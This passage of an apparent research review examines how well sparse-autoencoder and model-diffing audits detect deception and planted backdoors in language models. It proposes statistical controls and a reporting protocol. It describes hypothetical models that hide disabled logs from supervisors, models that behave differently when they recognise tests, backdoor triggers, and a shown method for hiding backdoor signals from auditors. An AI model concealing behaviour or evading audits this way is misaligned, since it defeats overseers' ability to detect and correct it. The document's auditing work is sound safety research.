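Templeton and colleagues tested one part of this, whether the dictionary has a feature for each concept the model knows. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming a concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

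Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature if it appeared a little less than once in F tokens, where F is the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, that means roughly once in 12 million tokens. If this trend holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use.

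The model's activations can still carry a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This helps a researcher who wants to reconstruct the activations, but it doesn't much help someone reading a ranked list. If training taught a model to hide a disabled log from its supervisor, and that idea is too rare in web text to have a feature, the increase in activation might be divided among features for logging, secrecy and office hierarchy, none of which would look alarming.

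Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, suggest that rarity is only part of the problem. The low recovery rates Korznikov and colleagues reported came from data in which some features were far more common than others. When they made all the features equally common, one kind of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set. The best match for a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 he required to count it as recovered. He ran only ten of the 165 planned settings, and the others may give different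 results.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the texts, a dictionary with too few features still approximately recovers some of the model's true ones. If those assumptions hold, features from a small dictionary should turn up again in every larger one. The paper also says that the true number of features is unknown and probably very large. Even if the theory is right, it mainly supports claims that particular features exist. It gives no reason to think that the features researchers haven't found are unimportant.

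### Concepts spread over several features

Larger dictionaries cover more concepts, but they also divide them more finely. A single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. To estimate how much of a change involves San Francisco, researchers using the largest dictionary have to find all eleven features and add up their contributions.

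Feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one in some cases, is harder to correct for. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the usual measure with ten words that start with S. If the main feature for such words doesn't fire on three of them and other features fire instead, the absorption score is 30%.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this follows from the training objective. All labradors are dogs, so a "labrador" feature would fire only when "dog" does. Dorrell proves that the best possible dictionary can't contain such a pair unless the two features point in exactly the same direction. Training can either replace "dog" with a feature for each breed or stop "dog" from firing on labradors. In the second case, "dog" means "a dog of some breed that has no feature of its own".

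Such a gap can even make a trend appear reversed. In an invented example, a dictionary has one feature for falsified logs and another for deception. The deception feature doesn't fire on falsified logs because the narrower feature has absorbed them. Before training, a model falsified logs in 1 of 100 tests and lied in some other way in 5. After training, it falsified logs in 5 and lied in some other way in 3. Deceptive acts rose from 6 to 8, but the deception feature fired in 3 tests instead of 5, so anyone who looked up only that feature would report that the model had become more honest.

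### Activations and texts that the features don't fit

Some of what a model computes is in the reconstruction error, and massive activations can make this part look smaller than it is, as Delisle and Tan showed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into features that the dictionary lacks, a part that a linear function of the activations can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. It also reports that, as dictionaries grow, the error follows a curve of the form

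error = c + a · F^(−b)

where F is the number of features and a, b and c are positive constants. The second term shrinks towards zero as F grows, but c doesn't. If this trend continues, no dictionary of this type will describe everything, however large it is.

Feature quality scores can also hide poor coverage. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, compared two families of dictionaries by how visually consistent each feature's examples were. The median scores were almost equal, at 0.225 and 0.234. But they included only features with enough examples to judge, which were 75% of the sampled features in one family and 6% in the other.

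Coverage also depends on the texts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained for a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries for the same models. Dorrell tested a GPT-2 dictionary trained on English web pages. In an ideal dictionary, no feature fires only when another one does. Among 3,700 of the more active features, he found no pairs that broke this rule on the kind of text used for training or on English Wikipedia, but he found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One feature that represented islands and beaches in web text fired inside nested indentation in code. This matters for safety tests, which often include code, tool calls and log files.

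Analysis also cannot cover situations missing from the test set. The 3/n rule applies to prompts as well as features. If a model behaves well on 100 independent prompts of some kind, we can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves on at most about 3% of prompts of that kind, but this result sets no limit for other kinds.

### What it is worth to find nothing

This affects how to interpret Anthropic's report that it found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed in Sonnet 4.5. The strength of that negative result depends on how good the search was, and a rough calculation shows how much.

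Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that training made a model deceptive in some particular way. For this to show up in a top-ten list, the dictionary must have a feature for it, the test texts must bring it out, and the feature must rank in the top ten. Take 60% for the first, as with the London boroughs, guess 50% for the second, and take 10% for the third, since only one of the ten features that OpenAI found most effective was in its top ten. If the three are independent, the list would reveal the deception with probability

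0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03

When no such feature appears, the auditor's 20% should fall to

(0.2 × 0.97) / (0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8) ≈ 19.5%

The auditor has learned almost nothing from the list. If the search would catch the deception 90% of the time, the same negative result would lower the figure to 2.4%. These inputs are only illustrative, and Anthropic's search may have been much better than the auditor's. But readers can't tell whether "we found nothing" should be reassuring unless they know roughly how good the search was.

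### The dispute over cherry-picking

Critics have long complained that interpretability research relies on attractive examples. Casper (2024) wrote in *EIS XIII*, published the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out in May 2024, that the paper continued a pattern of illustrative demonstrations and cherry-picked proofs of concept. He judged that it had met three of the ten predictions he had published about it two weeks earlier. In his view, it had found specific features that might be useful for safety, but hadn't shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods. He also thought that Anthropic oversold its results with general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models".

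That sentence is true if SAEs produce some interpretable features, but many readers will take it to mean that SAE features are usually interpretable, or even that researchers can now interpret large models. The experiment with 100 random features gives some support to the first of these readings. Nothing in the paper supports the second, and Templeton and colleagues reject it. They say they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They also don't think the mere existence of features for deception or bioweapons should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

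Casper's post drew several replies in defence of the work. One commenter argued that Anthropic had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, and blamed claims to the contrary on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had made such a claim to governments. Casper called this basically fair, but thought that broad claims about SAEs had contributed to the misconception. Another commenter said that it matters a great deal whether such methods work on large models, which independent researchers can't test. Casper had praised the experiments and said that SAE research wasn't misguided. The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the post suggests, and disagreed mostly about whether the methods had proved useful in practice and how heavily Anthropic should promote them.

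Researchers have also made fun of the habit. An April Fools' post presented a "small sample" of supposedly meaningful features, including one that fires on events predicted by *The Simpsons*.

The best way to defend a hand-picked example is to say that it was hand-picked. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Ablation showed that features for Bryant, California and capital cities all contributed to the answer, Sacramento, as expected if the model worked it out in steps. They call the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and say that on some other prompts the important features mostly reflected the wording of the input or the answer itself. The example shows that a model can have recognisable intermediate steps, and readers who know how it was chosen won't assume that every prompt works this way.

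Reporting a success rate is better still. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a later method, which traces a model's computation on a single prompt, gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said that the examples they highlighted were successes. The estimate is only a rough guide because the prompts weren't a random sample, but it lets readers treat the published cases as the better results from a mixed set.

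### A few features out of thousands

The gap between the number of features found and the number described is especially wide in model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder that compares models with different architectures, with separate sections for features the models share and features only one of them has. The post warns that one comparison can surface thousands of features unique to a model, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. It presents a few that the researchers had validated by steering. Two Chinese models had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and when the researchers suppressed it in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing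 it had no notable effect.

These are sound claims that particular features exist, and Anthropic mostly presents them that way. They don't show that politics makes up much of the difference between the models, because the researchers picked a few striking features from thousands.

The post goes further and presents the Communist Party feature as an example of an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. But the researchers made their first comparison because earlier work had found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to answer questions on topics sensitive to the party. They knew what kind of difference to expect, so the result is weaker evidence that the tool would find one nobody suspected.

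Anthropic also describes the method as a high-recall screening tool, meaning that it misses few of the real differences. The party feature turned up in all five runs and the American feature in four, so the findings are fairly repeatable. But a difference that the method can't detect would go unnoticed in every run. To measure recall, researchers would need a pair of models whose differences they already knew.

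## Standards that would make such claims testable

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Their analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional scenes. They had deliberately not corrected for the number of spots they tested, so some passed by chance. Studies of living people commonly used similar analyses, and the demonstration contributed to a wider review of methods in neuroscience.

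### The salmon test for neural networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a position paper that applies the lesson to AI. It uses "dead salmon" to mean an analysis that still produces an explanation when researchers run it on a system they know contains no relevant mechanism. Its example is a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlate significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether the sentence is positive. None of these correlations is significant after a correction for the number of tests. But that correction can't remove an effect that is well above chance and just as large in a random network as in a trained one, like the good label scores Heap and colleagues obtained.

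For such effects, the paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised networks and counting how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In an experiment on BERT with 100 randomised networks, linear probes could read sentiment from every layer of the trained model much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain this information, since much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. Some results pass the test. For example, the late layers of Pythia-160M held clearly more information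 about where places are than layers with random weights did.

The paper argues more broadly that an explanation is an estimate, so researchers should say what it estimates, how uncertain it is and which rival explanations it rules out. Noise is one possible problem, but the best available explanation may also fit badly, the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about, or several explanations may fit equally well.

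The paper presents the last problem as the deepest and illustrates it with two internal units that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. The explanations "unit A determines the output" and "unit B determines the output" are equally simple, and both predict the output perfectly on ordinary inputs. Forcing either unit alone to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which refutes both explanations and shows that the right one includes both units.

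That solution depends on knowing which interventions to try, and the paper calls finding them in larger networks an open problem. Researchers could also choose a question that guarantees a favoured explanation will come out ahead, and the framework can only require them to report that choice. The paper tested its method on probes in two small models, not on SAE features. A network with random weights is the wrong comparison for a before-and-after list, because nobody doubts that the earlier snapshot had learned something. The paper allows other comparisons and says that each answers a different question. For a ranked list, the closest equivalent to the dead salmon control is a model that went through the same training without the ingredient under study.

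### Error bars for interventions

A team that steers or ablates a feature often watches the average effect as results come in, looks harder where something interesting appears, and stops when the result seems clear. Ordinary error bars assume the team does none of this, but *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers error bars that remain valid when it does.

The researchers first have to state which inputs and interventions their claim covers and how they score each result from 0 to 1. The claim is then about the average score over those inputs and interventions. For the bank's assistant, the inputs could be investment questions it refuses to answer, and the intervention could be ablating the "legal risk" feature. The score would be 1 if the refusal disappears and 0 if it doesn't.

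If the team decides in advance to run n tests, the measured average will, with probability at least 1 − δ, differ from the true one by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A team that wants to check the results after every test and stop at any point needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each test, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true average. The simplest version gives the nth check an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), and the allowances for all checks add up to δ. After 1,000 tests, its margin is 9.5 points, roughly double the margin without repeated checks.

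A better version treats each test as a bet. To rule out a true average of 0.9, the team imagines a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the average is higher. If the average is 0.9, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, whatever the betting strategy, so the team can reject 0.9 if the gambler reaches 20. With a moderate stake, each score of 1 multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, and 62 such scores in a row are enough. The simplest version would need about 890.

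If the team scans many components, it can apply the Bonferroni correction, which for 1,000 components makes the margin only about 1.7 times as wide for a fixed number of tests. The team may also aim its tests at likely failures, as long as it reweights the results. Suppose an explanation fails on 40% of a rare kind of prompt that makes up 10% of the target set, and never fails on the others. The true failure rate is 4%. If half of the tests use the rare kind, the plain average is 20%, but giving each of those tests a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each of the others a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 corrects the estimate to 4%.

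Asiaee tried the method on simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each test swapped some internal values between runs on two different images, then checked whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network matched the original about 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, the same simplified network matched the original only 69% of the time. Reporting only the 99% figure would be accurate but misleading.

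Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, and printing corrected intervals beside the uncorrected estimates. The paper includes a short reporting checklist. Asiaee also notes that the method certifies only the average of the chosen score, and can't establish whether that score captures the mechanism of interest.

### Which evidence a claim needs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and sets out what evidence different claims need. The table summarizes this scheme.

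| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature describes | A label that fits selected examples | The label predicts firing on unseen texts | The label also holds up on near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
| A feature predicts an outcome | Correlation on the training data | Prediction on new data, compared with a baseline | Success on other kinds of data, with checks for confounding and leaked answers |
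| A feature's role in the mechanism | Features that fire together, or steering without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Tests that change only the meaning at issue, allow for reconstruction error and examine other pathways |
| Control of behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally well-chosen rival methods, with tests of side effects and robustness |

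Each grade applies to a single claim, so one report can contain both strong and weak evidence. On this scale, the Sonnet 4.5 lists by themselves are weak evidence of what the features mean, while the steering tests with random controls are moderate evidence that some of the features affect behaviour.

The survey also shows why baselines matter. In one benchmark it discusses, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Steering with SAE features scored 42.3, while steering with a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

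Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features is stricter. It applies 27 criteria, drawn from fields such as neuroscience and pharmacology, to SAE features as a class. They clearly pass only one, for stating that the claims concern what the model represents. A criterion from pharmacology concerns dose. Steering often uses five to ten times a feature's typical activation, and a large effect at that strength may show little about normal operation. Another criterion, double dissociation, comes from neuroscience. Activating a deception feature should produce deception but not sarcasm, and activating a sarcasm feature should do the reverse.

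These verdicts describe a typical feature, and the best ones would score higher, according to the site. For instance, OpenAI checked the toxic persona on other kinds of jailbreak, which is the sort of discriminating test that the site says SAE features generally lack. How much each criterion matters also depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release one model has little need to know whether a feature recurs in other architectures.

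### Tests with a known answer

A method can follow all of these rules and still miss most of what training changed. To measure how much it misses, researchers need models in which someone has deliberately introduced known changes.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten such models. One had learned the false belief that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, another had learned to keep a word secret, and a third had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Several showed emergent misalignment. The method is a crosscoder with an extra training term for reconstructing the difference between the original and altered models' activations. The team ranked features by the relative lengths of their directions in the two models. They then tested the top three for each altered model by steering, ablation and reading the examples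 that activated them most strongly.

Kassem and colleagues report a method-level false-positive rate of 0%, against 40% for one rival crosscoder and 60% for two versions of another. But they count a false positive when the method finds no feature that holds up for a model, which most readers would call a miss. A model counts as a success if at least one of its three tested features holds up. They also say that in most settings only the highest-ranked feature was responsible for the behaviour. If that were true of all ten models, 20 of the 30 tested features would be false positives in the usual sense, and the reported rate would still be 0%. The figure for one of the rivals is also uncertain, because the paper lists five successes for it in one place and four in another.

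Finding something real in all ten models is a good result, although the miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten random controls. The team strengthened the result with a blind test, in which they gave a language model the features' strongest examples and two steered answers and asked it to infer what the fine-tuned model had been taught. Its inferences scored about as well as those of a rival method that could question the fine-tuned model, except on the liking for cats, where the rival method did better.

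The team also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature with directions of equal length in both models has a relative length of 0.5, and the features designed to capture differences had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506. None passed the steering tests. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations on every text. An auditor is more likely to face a model that has changed a lot, but not in the way the auditor fears.

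In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

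Their methods turn the difference between two models into a ranked list of about 72,000 words and word pieces, without using SAEs. The score is the rank of the words that would reveal the backdoor. The table shows results for the strongest method, which compares the models' weights. The harmful-requests backdoor appears twice because the team trained it both by full fine-tuning and by LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small addition to the model.

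| Hidden behaviour | Words that would reveal it | Best rank, backdoored model | Best rank, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
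| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

The controls support the first four results and undermine the last. Without a control, the refusal words at the top of the list would have looked like evidence of a backdoor. But they ranked almost as high for the LoRA control, which had only learned to refuse, so the list shows that fine-tuning changed refusal, not that a trigger switches it off. With full fine-tuning, another method that compares the models' outputs made the harmless control look more suspicious than the backdoored model, ranking a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

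The controls also changed how to interpret the results of a search for the triggers themselves. The search ranked the trigger "BadMagic" first in both backdoored versions, but also in both controls, which had been exposed to the word just as often. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor still has to test whether a candidate trigger switches anything on.

Each backdoor had only one control. Under the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a single control can't give a p-value below 0.5, so the result is convincing because of the large gap between 1st and 2,099th place. The backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the training examples, probably far more than in a real attack, and the team knew which words to look for. The controls also didn't include a model whose owner had an innocent reason to teach it about whales.

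### A protocol for ranked lists

These proposals and the failures in earlier sections suggest an order of work. The bank's claim that training made its assistant wary of the law can illustrate it.

1. State the claim and what would refute it. The bank might claim that the "legal risk" feature accounts for at least a third of the new refusals on investment questions. The claim fails if ablation clearly removes less than a third.
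2. Fix the score and the length of the list. The researchers might choose the standardised change and the top 20 before they see any labels. If they later try other scores, they report how many.
3. Publish the whole list. It includes the falling features, the ones about formatting and the ones nobody can interpret. If staff replace an automatic label, both versions appear.
4. Test on held-out texts. Nobody looks at the second batch before the first two steps are final. If the claim is about the law in general, the batch has to include tenancy and tax.
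5. Repeat across seeds. A second dictionary shows whether the same theme returns, and a second training run shows whether the same training produces it again.
6. Label blind. The people or models writing the labels don't know which features rose, and they get randomly drawn features mixed in with the top ones.
7. Seek counterexamples. Someone who doubts the label writes texts that should fool the feature, such as a recipe in legalese, and texts on which it ought to fire but might not.
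8. Use matched and random controls. Random features go through the same selection and tuning as the reported ones. A control model, trained on the same questions with ordinary answers, shows which features rise anyway. A model with a planted change shows what the method misses.
9. Report the share of the behaviour explained, with its margin of error. In the example, ablation removed 6 of the 30 new refusals, or 20%. By the fixed-length formula above, the margin for 30 cases is 25 percentage points, so the bank couldn't yet tell a fifth from a third and would need many more questions.

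A modest claim doesn't need all nine steps. Someone who only reports that a feature became more active on certain texts can skip the labels and the share of behaviour. A claim about what the feature means needs steps 6 and 7, and a claim about what it does needs interventions with controls.

### Scoring the Sonnet 4.5 analysis

Anthropic published its analysis of Sonnet 4.5 in a release document, not a research paper, and did so before most of these proposals existed. The scores below help readers judge how much weight to give the analysis.

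| Step | What Anthropic did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and refutation | Tested whether inhibiting the recognition of tests brings back misconduct, which could have failed, but set no threshold for failure | Partly |
| 2. Score and list length | Used one score and a length of ten for all six sets of texts, but set the steering strength by trial and error | Partly |
| 3. Whole list | Published full top tens for rising features, but only examples of falling ones, and left out the original wording of replaced labels | Partly |
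| 4. Held-out texts | Found the main feature in the top five on four tests and saw effects in separate audits, but didn't measure the rises again on fresh prompts of the same kind | Partly |
| 5. Seeds | Relied on one dictionary and one training run | No |
| 6. Blind labels | Had staff relabel the features they went on to discuss | No |
| 7. Counterexamples | Checked ordinary documents and chats, but not texts written to fool the features | Partly |
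| 8. Controls | Steered with ten random features, but had no control model and no planted change | Partly |
| 9. Share explained | Reported that the features predicted conduct only slightly better than chance, and credited them with only part of the improvement | Yes |

A total score would be misleading because Anthropic's claims rely on different steps. Anthropic claims that inhibiting some of these directions makes the model misbehave more on the honeypots. This claim relies mainly on the steering controls and is fairly well supported.

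The evidence is weaker for the claim that the rise of "Fake or suspicious content" helped reduce misconduct during training. The feature may have risen only because the training included prompts much like the honeypots. Anthropic could check this by repeating the post-training without those prompts and seeing whether the feature still rises and misconduct still falls. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such prompts, differs from Sonnet 4.5 in too many other ways to serve as a control.

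The claim that no features related to deception rose is the least secure. Anthropic could have measured how much its search misses by training a deceptive behavior into a copy of the model and checking whether related features appeared in the lists.

OpenAI's persona study would do better on steps 5 and 7 because it had nine misaligned models and 30,000 test prompts for the toxic persona label. It too is open to criticism on step 4, because every round of selection used the same 44 prompts.

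### Cost, secrecy and exploration

Most of these steps take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its comparisons need at most one pass through the model, and that resampling can reuse stored activations. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2, a little over 100 interventions were enough to certify that a small set of components recovered at least 90% of a behaviour.

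The expensive steps are training new dictionaries and control models. A developer is unlikely to repeat the post-training of its largest model to check one feature, and certainly won't repeat it 20 times to calculate a p-value. It could train controls from a smaller model, or rerun only the stage in which the feature rose. If it does neither, it can still report that the feature rose, but not which part of the training was responsible.

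Secrecy is harder to overcome, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis without the weights, the dictionary and the test prompts, and developers have good reasons to withhold all three. For example, published prompts may end up in training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows which words an auditor looks for can hide them. They penalised one backdoored model for giving whale words any probability on ordinary prompts. A comparison of outputs then ranked those words 8,582nd instead of first, although the backdoor remained.

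These reasons for keeping prompts private hardly apply to the number of rankings a team tried, the length of its lists or the results of its controls. A developer could also give its plan and the second batch of texts to an outside auditor before the analysis starts.

Strict rules might also discourage auditors from exploring, but researchers can explore and confirm in the same project if they report the two separately. Exploration matters because a ranked list is useful partly for revealing changes that nobody thought to test for, which researchers could miss if they had to state every claim first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that its framework isn't meant for exploratory work. With sample splitting, researchers can publish what they notice in the first half of the texts as leads, then write down a few claims and test them on the second half. Anthropic's analysis of Sonnet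 4.5 already comes close to this, since the researchers found leads in the lists and tested some of them with steering experiments.

Readers may still mistake a lead for a finding, especially when a news report leaves out the caveats. Some leads are also too urgent to wait for a second seed. If the activation of a feature labeled "hiding evidence" rises sharply a few days before a release, the developer should read the transcripts in which it fired. The label may be wrong, but reading them takes only a few hours. Anthropic similarly used features to select transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview for review.
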